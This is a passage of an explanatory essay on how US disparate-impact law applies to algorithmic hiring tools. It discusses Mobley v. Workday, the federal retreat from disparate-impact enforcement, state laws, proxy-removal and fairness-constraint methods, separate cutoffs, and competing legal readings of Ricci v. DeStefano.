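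Drawing lots is an obvious alternative to the club tool, because it would select equally able workers with no expected disparity. Most cases will involve a trade-off. Suppose a second version of a tool raises the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.85 but lowers the share of correct predictions from 80% to 79%. The statute sets no rule for weighing accuracy against disparity, so a court would have to decide whether the second version served the employer's purpose well enough. The statute also does not define what counts as refusing an alternative. An applicant usually learns how a tool works only during a lawsuit, after the employer has finished hiring. The employer could then argue that it never refused an alternative because nobody had proposed one.

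### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies recruitment software to other companies. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023. He holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform without getting any. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. His *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) treats the use of Workday's screening tools as a single policy that covered every applicant on the platform.

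Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed an earlier version of the complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace (2024) reports that this version did not make clear which tool had caused the harm or who had used it. In July, Lin (2024) allowed the amended complaint's disparate-impact claims for race, age and disability to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had argued that its tools varied from customer to customer and so were not one practice. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component, given how many different employers had rejected Mobley.

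Workday had also argued that these laws did not cover a software vendor. Title VII defines an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and Lin held that Workday could be one if its customers had given it the job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. She gave the example of a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if agents could not be liable either, nobody would be held responsible. Lin rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it found candidates for employers.

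She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. This is the pattern the paradox predicts for a group-blind algorithm. Workday says its technology considers only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. If that is true, Workday has a good defense against a charge of disparate treatment but no defense on that ground against one of disparate impact.

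Mobley's record of rejections was enough at that stage because the judge had to assume that his allegations were true. But the record is weak evidence. An applicant with a 2% chance of success at each of 100 jobs would be rejected for all of them about 13% of the time. One person's rejections also cannot show whether race, age, disability or something else was responsible, so the plaintiffs need data on many applicants.

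In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that, by Workday's own account, some 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its system in the relevant period. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard for provisional approval is low and that defendants typically ask the court to undo the approval once both sides have exchanged evidence. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' law firms, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks (2026).

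Getting the data has proved difficult. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. The magistrate judge also declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, which Workday had no right to demand from them. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The ruling gives companies a reason to test their tools through their lawyers, but a company that keeps its test results secret can hardly also rely on them to prove that its tool is fair.

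Workday has lost most of the legal arguments throughout the case. On 6 March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law allows job applicants, not only employees, to bring disparate-impact claims. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers this unsurprising, although Workday had cited decisions from two federal appeals courts in other regions. On 22 June, Lin ruled that the plaintiffs, by then four people, could use California's discrimination law even for applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that a vendor is liable under that law for its own conduct, even if its customers are not liable.

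The June ruling also allowed a disability claim based on proxies to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example of such a proxy. Lin struck out a claim of bias against Asian American applicants and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools on its own job candidates, because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add them. On 6 July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

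No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools produce a disparity, whether they are job-related or whether a better alternative exists. Lin has held only that Workday can be an agent if the alleged facts are true. Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". After more than three years, *Mobley* has established that a case of this kind can get past the opening stage, but not whether one can be won.

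### Who can still sue

The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday first tried to have his amended complaint dismissed. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency relied on its own guidance about algorithms and adverse impact, which it later deleted. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability from their enforcement of civil rights law. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the EEOC then dropped its pending disparate-impact cases and stopped funding state agencies for bringing such claims. A new enforcement plan in June 2026 prioritized disparate treatment. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers were increasingly relying on AI tools that can be biased.

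The agency has also been removing the rules and records that supported these cases. In July 2026 it voted two to one to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports the agency's view that the requirement may promote discrimination rather than reduce it. Less than two months before the vote, the magistrate judge in *Mobley* had ordered Workday to produce its own reports of this kind. In October the agency rescinded its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record, according to *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026).

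The proposed withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines could matter more to employers than to applicants. The Guidelines explain in detail how to validate a selection procedure. Without them, employers would still have to prove business necessity in court, but with less official advice on how to do it. Plaintiffs would lose the Guidelines' warning about biased performance measures, although they could still cite *Albemarle*.

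Applicants can still sue. Someone with a Title VII claim must first file a charge with the EEOC, but if the agency does not pursue it, the applicant can obtain a notice of the right to sue and go to court alone. Losing the agency's help is a considerable practical disadvantage, because the EEOC can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins, while a private applicant must first get past a motion to dismiss. *Mobley* shows how long that step and the later dispute over data can take.

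Applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims under some states' laws. Epstein Becker Green lists California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota among the states that already recognised such claims, and reports that Illinois and Maryland have passed bills to write them into statute. In December 2025, New York and New Jersey expanded their own disparate-impact rules, citing the executive order as a reason. Both individuals and state agencies can bring cases, so a national employer may face considerable legal risk in the states where it hires even if it faces little from the federal government.

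Some states have gone further and made rules specifically for algorithms. California's regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's existing discrimination law to these systems, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant in a lawsuit. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, which is one way a group-blind algorithm can discriminate.

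In 2024, Colorado passed a statute requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. With or without the statute, applicants there can bring disparate-impact claims under the state's ordinary discrimination law.

New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool. But the published ratio gives rejected applicants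 evidence of disparity, which Mobley was still trying to obtain after three years of litigation.

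## Ways an algorithm can use information about groups

An auditor who calculates impact ratios for New York City needs data on applicants' sex, race and ethnicity, but the screening tool does not. This difference matters for premise 4 of the paradox (an employer cannot remove a disparity without using information about group membership) because "using" covers several acts that affect applicants in very different ways.

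To compare these uses, we can imagine two applicants whose files are identical except that one belongs to group A and the other to group B. The table lists the uses from the furthest from an individual's score to the closest.

| Use of group information | What the employer does | Can identical files get different scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing | Compares the tool's results by group | No |
| Choosing among models | Builds several tools and picks one partly for its impact ratio | No |
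| Training only | Adds group membership to the past records, but not to new applications | No |
| Input | Gives the model each new applicant's group | Yes |
| Added points or separate cutoffs | Raises one group's scores or lowers its cutoff | Yes with added points; with separate cutoffs, the scores match but the decisions can differ |

Auditing alone changes nobody's score, but choosing among models does, because models that predict equally well overall can still rank individuals differently, as Kim points out in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). The employer then applies the chosen model to everyone. But a developer who tries thousands of versions and keeps the one with the best ratio is doing manually what some training methods do automatically, so the second and third rows of the table overlap.

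A model that uses applicants' group membership can weight the same qualification differently for each group. Kim cites an example from Dwork and colleagues in which one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and another steers them towards finance. A group-blind model that rewards finance will underrate the most talented people in the first group, while a model that uses group membership can reward engineering in the first group and finance in the second. The race-aware algorithm in the college simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues admitted more Black students for a similar reason.

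Using an applicant's group as an input can do harm when the labels are biased. In the club example, where recruiters hired 30% of group A and 18% of an equally able group B, a model that used each applicant's group would give every place to group A.

### Training with group data and averaging it out

In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a way to use group data in training and then neutralize it. The developer fits the model to past records with group membership among the inputs. When scoring new applicants, the developer enters the average value of group membership for every applicant instead of each person's own.

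The blind model in the club example gave members an advantage of 7.2 percentage points (27.6% against 20.4%), all of which came from group membership. Group A makes up 80% of members and 20% of non-members, a difference of 0.6, and the recruiters hired A at a rate 12 points higher than B. Multiplying the two gives 7.2 points. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model lacks an input that matters, it shifts that input's weight to others that correlate with it. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) traces this account of proxies back at least to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission.

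A model that has group data no longer needs the club. Within group A, recruiters hired 30% of members and 30% of non-members, and within group B, 18% of each. The model therefore learns this formula:

predicted rate = 18% + 12 points × (share of group A) + 0 × (club membership)

In the training records, the share of group A is 1 for someone in A and 0 for someone in B. For new applicants, the developer enters 0.5, because half of them belong to each group. The same formula then gives every applicant 24%, so the proxy no longer affects the result. The employer does not need to know any new applicant's group. Because the model ranks all applicants equally, the employer needs another way to fill its 48 places. A lottery would take 24 people from each group on average.

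Most real inputs are more useful than the club. Suppose that 60 people in group A and 40 in group B hold a professional certificate. Within each group, recruiters hired certificate holders 20 percentage points more often than other applicants. They also hired people from A eight points more often than people from B with the same certificate status. A blind model gives the certificate a weight of 21.6 points, of which 1.6 are a proxy effect (8 × 0.2). Averaging out group membership brings the weight back to 20. Deleting the certificate would also remove the proxy effect, but the model would lose a useful predictor. Pope and Sydnor therefore present their method as more accurate than a ban on contentious inputs.

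In the certificate example, the method does not remove all of the disparity. If the employer fills its 48 places at random from the certificate holders, it will select an average of 28.8 people from A and 19.2 from B. The impact ratio is 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule even though no proxy effect remains. The remaining disparity arises because more people in A hold certificates, and the employer would have to defend it by showing that the certificate matters for the job.

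Averaging also cannot correct a biased input. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, managers gave every woman the lowest rating. Averaging would give these meaningless ratings the weight that is appropriate for men's ratings, and so lower every woman's score. In the club example, if recruiters had favoured club members within each group, club membership would still carry some weight, and the employer would again select mostly people from A.

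### The hair-length example

Many training-only methods go beyond removing proxy effects and require the finished model to select each group at nearly the same rate. The best-known criticism of these methods is *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017), which uses the term "disparate learning processes" for methods that use group data in training but produce a model that runs without it. Typically, the developer adds a constraint that limits how closely the model's decisions may correlate with group membership. Because the model has no group data when it scores people, it can raise a group's selection rate only by rewarding characteristics that are common in that group.

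Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 2,000 simulated job candidates. Women had 5 years of work experience on average and men had 11. Women also had longer hair. Past hiring depended only on experience, and candidates with about ten years had an even chance of being hired. The researchers trained a model on 70% of the cases, using a method by Zafar and colleagues to equalize men's and women's hiring rates, and tested it on the rest.

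The method nearly equalized selection rates, with women's at about 105% of men's, but it did so by rewarding long hair. Several women whom the old process would have hired lost their places because their hair was short. They had more than 12 years of experience and were among the best-qualified members of the group the method was meant to help. Several long-haired men gained places that their experience would not have earned them.

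The constraint caused this result. If the developer had instead averaged out group membership, hair length would have received no weight, because it did not predict hiring among men or among women. Women would also have kept their lower selection rate, because they had less experience. Lipton and colleagues' definition covers both methods, but the hair-length objection applies only to the one that requires equal rates.

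### Why separate cutoffs are more accurate

The same paper proves a general result about an employer that has already decided what share of each group to select. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant has a good outcome, given both their file and their group. Each selection adds *p* − ½ to a total that rises and falls with the model's accuracy, so the employer gets the most correct predictions by selecting the people with the highest *p* in each group. In practice, it sets one cutoff for A and another for B. A training-only method that selects the same share of each group can match this accuracy only by selecting the same people, because selecting anyone else means passing over someone in the same group with a higher *p*.

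Lipton and colleagues also consider files that reveal group membership exactly. A model can then work out each applicant's group from the other inputs and reproduce any policy that uses group directly, including separate cutoffs. They argue that such a model should be as legally suspect as one that receives the group openly. It would pass the test of identical files only because no two people from different groups would have identical files. Kim illustrates the danger with a developer who uses racial data in training to find close proxies for a group, then builds a model to exclude that group's members.

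"Accuracy" in the theorem means agreement with the recorded outcome, so if the records are biased, the most accurate rule may not find the best workers. The bias matters less if it fell evenly within each group. If recruiters wrongly rejected 40% of deserving people in group B at random, every *p* in B would fall by the same proportion and the order within B would not change, so the right people would still be at the top of B's list. If the recruiters were harsher on some members of B than on others, the order would be wrong too. The theorem also assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced or unrepresentative data can make them hard to estimate.

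### How large the difference is in practice

Lipton and colleagues tested the argument on real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university. The faculty had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so the researchers added bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. They then trained models on half of the records.

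The inputs revealed little about sex. A model built to predict it from them scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even so, the method of Zafar and colleagues, which uses sex only during training, changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, and five of those students were women whose files resembled men's. The ratio of women's admission rate to men's rose from 0.714 without any correction to 0.776, the highest the method could reach and still below the 0.8 set by the four-fifths rule. Separate cutoffs for men and women reached only 0.783 at the same accuracy, but they could bring the rates close to equal with a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy.

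The researchers repeated the comparison on five public datasets. The protected group was women in the income and credit data and was defined by marital status in the others. The table gives the protected group's selection rate divided by the other group's.

| Prediction | No correction | Training-only method | Separate cutoffs at the same accuracy as the training-only method |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
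| Response to marketing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee departure | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer departure | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Separate cutoffs came closer to parity in every case than the training-only method, which slightly widened the gap on two datasets. On the credit data, the training-only method also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. However, Lipton and colleagues tested only one such method, and it satisfies its constraint only approximately. The theorem shows that no training-only method can beat separate cutoffs, but a better one might come much closer. None of the datasets recorded an employer choosing among applicants.

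Lipton and colleagues see other advantages in separate cutoffs. The employer keeps the ranking within each group and can set the cutoffs so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place they would otherwise have had. Policymakers can also understand and debate a difference between two cutoffs more easily than a setting inside a training procedure. Yet Congress restricted this approach more directly than the others when it banned the use of different cutoffs for employment tests in 1991. Lipton and colleagues do not say how large a difference would be justified, and they accept that people may regard separate cutoffs as discrimination in some settings.

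### Replies and later evidence

In *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2020), Harned, a lawyer, and Wallach, a Microsoft researcher, defend training-only methods as a "Goldilocks" solution between a fully blind model and one that sees each applicant's race. They compare these methods to auditing because both use group data to make a process fairer without using it to judge an individual. The comparison is only partly fair, because a training-only method changes who gets an interview, while an audit leaves the scores unchanged.

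Harned and Wallach concede in a footnote that the method could amount to disparate treatment if it separated applicants by proxies irrelevant to the job. They warn employers against a "kitchen sink" approach to choosing inputs. That is a good answer to the hair-length example, since no sensible employer would record hair length, but a weaker one for résumés, which are full of hobbies and activities that reveal sex. In the admissions test, some women lost places because of ordinary information, such as their country and field of interest.

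*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives a more realistic example. A method that demands equal rates for men and women may favour applicants in human-computer interaction, a field that more women have chosen, over applicants in machine learning. A woman in machine learning would then be worse off for having entered a field with few women. The paper argues that such methods ignore the cause of a disparity and could change people's incentives in ways that strengthen the injustice the methods are meant to correct.

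Later work on neural networks also supports the criticism. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus and Kleindessner, 2022) found that networks trained to select groups at equal rates often did so by encoding race or gender internally. The more strongly training enforced equal rates, the more accurately the researchers could recover a person's group from the network's internal state. They then built a network that explicitly predicted group membership alongside the original task and combined the two predictions. Its decisions closely matched those of networks trained with existing methods. They conclude that the existing methods treat people differently by group and are probably unlawful in many American settings.

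Kim answers that lower accuracy and harm to some members of the protected group are reasons to prefer another policy but do not show that a method is illegal. She also thinks that the stage at which a method uses group data does not by itself determine whether the method is legal. An employer that can give a substantive reason for changing its model, such as unreliable data, is in a stronger legal position than one that changed it only to make the numbers match.

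### Removing proxies one by one

Employers often simply delete the inputs that carry information about race or sex. In 2012, Xerox used a system built by Evolv to predict which applicants would stay in the job. One of the best predictors was the distance between an applicant's home and the office. Harned and Wallach report that Xerox realized distance could also stand in for race, so it gave up this useful predictor. The remaining inputs could still have included other proxies.

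Deleting the proxy works perfectly in the club example because the club is the only proxy and predicts nothing about ability. If the records also listed a second society with a similar membership, a model retrained without the club would give the society the club's old weight. Amazon's engineers faced this problem when they neutralized the word "women's" but could not be sure they had found every other proxy.

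Deleting one proxy can increase the disparity. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) describes a simulation in which two inputs together acted as a proxy. When the researchers removed one of them and retrained the model, their measure of disparity rose from 14.0% to 24.8%. They reduced the disparity to zero by altering one group's data before the model scored it, a correction that used group membership directly. The simulation was designed to produce this effect, so it does not show how often real deletions increase disparity. Because the effect is possible, however, an employer needs group data to measure the results again after each deletion.

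Statistics alone also cannot show which inputs to delete. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* describes two inputs that always have the same value and so predict the outcome equally well. An auditor will conclude that whichever input they start with is a proxy for the other. Someone has to decide which one has a legitimate connection to the job. Kim accordingly sees little legal difficulty when a designer drops an irrelevant high school activity from the inputs because of its racial impact, but is less sure about software that automatically deletes inputs until the disparity is small enough.

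### What premise 4 gets right

Premise 4 is true of measuring the disparity. An employer can delete an input, hold a lottery or predict a different outcome without group data, but it needs to compare the groups to tell whether the disparity is gone.

More ambitious corrections need more information. An employer needs to know the group membership of past applicants, but not of new ones, to stop proxies from carrying a uniform bias between groups into new scores. If the groups also differ in a relevant input, such as the certificate, removing the proxy effects will not produce equal selection rates. An employer that still wants equal rates from the same inputs and the same ranking must either reward characteristics that are more common in one group, as in the hair-length example, or use each applicant's group directly.

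Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that an employer can correct a biased tool only by scoring applicants by their own race or sex. The paradox then depends more on premise 5, and its defenders must explain why it is disparate treatment to use group data from past applicants to build a formula that gives identical files the same score.

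## Which uses of group information count as disparate treatment

According to premise 5 of the paradox, an employer that uses group information to remove a disparity commits disparate treatment. People who accept this premise usually rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which held a city liable for discrimination because of what it did to avoid a different discrimination suit. The case involved promotion exams, so its relevance to algorithms depends on what exactly the city did wrong.

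### The New Haven exams

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The results would determine promotions for the next two years. The Supreme Court noted that many candidates had studied for months and made considerable personal sacrifices to do so.

The law professor Jason Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, describes how the city's contractor tried to make the exams fair. It interviewed firefighters to learn what the jobs involved, and it deliberately interviewed a disproportionate number from minority groups. Each panel that assessed the oral exam had three members, two of them from minority groups. White candidates still did much better. These were the results for lieutenant:

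| Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43 | 25 | 58.1% | 1.00 |
| Black | 19 | 6 | 31.6% | 0.54 |
| Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 0.34 |

Both ratios are far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and the gap was even wider among the top scorers. Only the ten highest scorers could compete for the eight vacant lieutenant posts, and all ten were white. Of the nine who could compete for the seven captain posts, seven were white and two were Hispanic.

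People on both sides threatened to sue. After a bitter public debate, the city's civil service board split two to two on certifying the results, so they never took effect. The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case were 17 white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed but lost their chance of promotion.

The lower courts sided with the city, reasoning that wanting to avoid a test with a racially disparate impact is not an intention to discriminate. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. It held that the lower courts had looked at the city's aim and ignored its conduct. The city had rejected the results "solely because the higher scoring candidates were white", and however good its aim, that was disparate treatment unless it had a legal justification.

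### A strong basis in evidence

The Court held that an employer may take a race-based step to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise be liable. A large gap in pass rates does not meet this standard by itself, because an employer with such a gap can still avoid liability by showing that its test is job-related. New Haven therefore also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact.

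It had neither. Its main critic of the exams was a business rival of the contractor. One proposed alternative was to cut the written exam's share of the total score from 60% to 30%, but the Court found no evidence that this would identify good officers equally well. A federal appeals court later explained the standard in *United States v. Brennan* (2011), which King and Wang quote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*. The standard requires "more than a mere fear of litigation" but less evidence than a plaintiff would need to win.

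Bent doubts that an employer with a trained model could meet this standard, because a court may well find the model job-related. The club tool would be an exception, since it only imitated recruiters' past decisions. An employer that could prove its own tool did the same would have a much stronger basis than New Haven had. The standard is therefore easiest to meet for the worst tools, including the kind that creates the paradox. But the same evidence would also help the applicants whom the tool had already rejected.

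The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, would accept almost any rational practice as a business necessity. Employers would then win nearly all disparate-impact cases. Few could meet the standard, because they would seldom have good reason to expect to lose.

### Two readings of the decision

On a broad reading of *Ricci*, an employer commits disparate treatment whenever it changes how it selects people because of the racial pattern in the results. The facts support this reading more than its critics tend to admit. New Haven threw out everyone's test results, including those of the Black and Hispanic candidates who had passed, and it promoted nobody in place of the white candidates. Although this act was neutral in form, the Court called it "express, race-based decisionmaking". The same description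 could apply to retraining a model because it selects too few Black applicants.

Kim reads the decision narrowly and argues that the city's mistake was to take away results that people had relied on. The Court traced the injury to the "high, and justified, expectations" of the candidates who had taken the exams. It also wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Kim adds that the Court seemed to approve of the contractor's precautions, which were plainly race-conscious. If every race-conscious choice were disparate treatment, those precautions would have been unlawful too.

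The narrow reading fits the opinion better, but reliance cannot be the whole explanation. Title VII protects all job applicants, even though most have no right to the job and have not prepared for any particular selection method. New Haven also differed from an employer that changes a test before anyone takes it, because the city already knew who would lose by its decision and what race they were.

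The appeals court in *Brennan* similarly distinguished an employer that sets up a procedure in advance to promote equal opportunity from one that throws out a procedure's results because of their racial or gender composition. *Ricci* governs the second employer. But the court said only that the first employer's procedure "may constitute an affirmative action plan", which the employer might still have to defend under the older Supreme Court cases of *Weber* and *Johnson*. Kim goes further and argues that many changes made in advance need no defence.

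### Retraining at three different times

Suppose an employer tests a screening tool on the records of 200 past applicants, and the tool selects 30 of the 100 in group A and 18 of the 100 in group B. The employer retrains it, and the new version selects 26 and 22, which raises the impact ratio from 0.60 to 0.85. The two readings of *Ricci* treat this change differently depending on when it happens.

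| When the employer retrains | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Disparate treatment, unless the Court's remarks on test design cover it | Lawful |
| After launch, for future applicants only | Disparate treatment | Lawful |
| After scoring, with the same applicants scored again | Disparate treatment without a strong basis in evidence | The same, if the applicants could legitimately expect the first scores to count |

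The broad reading is weakest before an employer starts using a model, because no applicant has a score to lose yet and the Court expressly allowed employers to think about race when designing a fair test. Defenders of the broad reading can answer that designing a fair test differs from designing one to reach a particular ratio. That distinction is reasonable, but anyone who draws it concedes that an employer may sometimes change a model because of what it learned about race.

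Suppose the employer uses the first version in January and switches to the second for February's applicants. The people selected in January keep their interviews. According to Kim, future applicants are not entitled to an employer's past criteria, so the switch takes nothing from them. But the employer should check what it promised the January applicants. New Haven's test results were to stay valid for two years, and Bent infers that the city might not have been free to discard them after filling only the first vacancies. An employer that tells applicants it will keep their scores on file for later openings could face the same problem.

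Rescoring the January applicants comes closest to what New Haven did. At least four people from group A would lose interviews, and the employer could name them. Kim thinks *Ricci* has little relevance to most changes of model because these tools generally use existing data, so nobody spends months preparing for them. That would make the applicants' loss smaller, but a court might still find that they lost an interview because of race. The employer would be wise to get strong evidence against the first version before withdrawing any interviews. If it has time, it could also interview everyone whom either version selected, so that nobody loses an interview.

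### Whether group-aware design is discrimination at all

Bent and Kim both want employers to be able to correct biased algorithms, but they disagree about whether the correction is discrimination. Bent imagines an employer that tells its software to pick good employees subject to a race-aware fairness constraint, such as selecting each group at a similar rate. If a rejected applicant sued, Bent thinks the applicant would have a sufficient initial case of disparate treatment, and the employer would have to justify the constraint.

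Bent argues that although a computer has no intentions, the person who programmed it to follow the constraint intended to use race. The applicant must also show that race made a difference to the decision. To test this, he proposes removing the constraint, running the software again and comparing the results. If the software selects the applicant only when the constraint is off, the constraint caused the rejection. In practice, an applicant could do this only after surviving a motion to dismiss and obtaining the employer's code and data.

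Kim replies that Bent skips the question of whether anyone suffered discrimination. Employers lawfully do many things with race in mind, and a court asks for a justification only after it finds discrimination. She cites *Duffy v. Wolle*, in which a man lost a job to a woman after the employer advertised nationwide to attract a diverse pool of candidates. The appeals court held that having to compete with a larger number of qualified people was not a harm the law recognises.

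Kim applies the same reasoning to algorithms. If supervisors gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive colleagues, she sees no disparate treatment in removing those ratings from the training data. White applicants may do worse as a result, but they had no right to benefit from a biased measure. She also sees no disparate treatment in collecting more data on a group that the records underrepresent. But she thinks that choosing a fixed percentage of each racial group probably breaks the law.

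The comparison with recruitment is helpful but incomplete. National advertising brings in more competitors without changing the standard for choosing among them, whereas retraining changes who wins among the same competitors. Kim's example of the biased ratings is more convincing, because the employer can defend the change without mentioning the final numbers, on the ground that the ratings were wrong and a sensible employer would stop using them.

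### Which model to compare with

Kim also challenges Bent's test of causation, arguing that there is no single correct model from which a group-aware model departs. Developers choose among data sources, inputs and types of algorithm, and chance also affects the resulting model. Kim cites research by Black and Fredrikson showing that removing one person from the training data can change the outcome for someone else "with surprising frequency". An applicant rejected by the group-aware model might also have lost under many other models the employer could have built.

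This is a good answer when the developer considers group results from the beginning, because there is no earlier version to compare. It is much less convincing when an employer already has a finished tool, measures an impact ratio of 0.60 and retrains it. The first version still exists, so a rejected applicant can ask what score it would have given. The employer can also hold the data and the random choices fixed and change only the constraint, as Bent suggests. The applicant does not always have to prove that the result would have been different. Under Title VII, an employer is liable if race was "a motivating factor" in its decision, although the remedies are narrower if it would have made the same decision anyway.

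In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Gorsuch proposed another version of the test: change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. When the applicant's race is changed, a model passes if it used group data only in training, because it gives otherwise identical files the same score, but a model that takes race as an input can fail. Kim considers this the wrong question for an algorithm and would instead ask what would have happened if the designers had not taken race into account.

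Kim's version of the question helps her defend some models that use race as an input, such as one that learns that the same qualification means different things in different groups. But it makes training-only models harder to defend, because under her version it doesn't matter that changing an applicant's race wouldn't change their score. Kim and Bent ask similar questions, but disagree about whether they can be answered reliably. Title VII refers to "such individual's race", which better fits the simpler test of whether changing the applicant's race changes the score. A judge who follows the text closely may therefore be more sympathetic to training-only models than Bent expects.

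The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause is a further obstacle for public employers. According to Kim, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang concluded in 2020 that algorithmic fairness methods pose "serious legal risks" under that clause. They recommended that a public body measure its own past discrimination and fit the correction to it. Kim objects that such discrimination is very hard to prove and that few agencies will collect evidence against themselves. She adds that poor data can bias a model even if no official ever meant to discriminate, and argues that agencies should be free to correct that bias.

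If Kim is right, an employer that removed a source of bias has not discriminated and does not have to justify the correction. If Bent is right, the employer does have to justify it, most plausibly as affirmative action. Kim wrote in 2022 that there was no case law on this exact question. *Mobley v. Workday* is unlikely to create any, because its plaintiffs object to the disparities that Workday's tools allegedly cause, not to a correction.

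### Employers that look for an alternative themselves

King and Wang, lawyers at the employment law firm Littler Mendelson, point out that an employer must adopt a less discriminatory alternative if a plaintiff proves that one exists, but that an employer who adopts the same alternative voluntarily may fear a claim from the applicants who lose out.

Relying on plaintiffs to prove that an alternative selection method exists has not worked, and King and Wang could find no case in which a plaintiff won this way. In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles*, Hispanic auditors offered expert evidence that candidates with Spanish surnames did better in interviews than in written exams, but they lost because they had not shown that interviews would meet the city's standards for hiring on merit. Plaintiffs rarely have the data or money to design a selection method, whereas an employer with a trained model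 has both.

King and Wang suggest constraining the model during development. Suppose women make up 30% of the current workforce. The developer considers only models for which women make up at least 30% of those selected in the development data, and picks the most accurate. The employer then uses that model on new applicants without any minimum, so women might make up 25% of those selected, or 40%. King and Wang argue that this is not a quota because the constraint applies to the choice of model, not to the people the model selects.

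They also argue that finding such a model would give the employer a strong basis in evidence, because the employer could be liable for refusing to use a model that predicts performance about as well as the old one and has less disparate impact. This argument could protect the employer even on the broad reading of *Ricci*.

It depends on the two models being about equally accurate, and no court has said how close they must be. King and Wang point out that a test of statistical significance would be stricter for large companies. If accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, the difference is well within chance when each model is tested on 1,000 people, but more than five standard errors when each is tested on 100,000. Bent is more pessimistic because he thinks a fairness constraint always makes a model less accurate. That is true only compared with the best possible model. An employer's current tool may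 not be the best, and several models may be equally good.

The 30% minimum is a bigger legal weakness because it exposes the employer to the objection that it changed its model only to improve the numbers. King and Wang acknowledge that courts disagree about how to distinguish a goal from a quota.

### The score-adjustment ban

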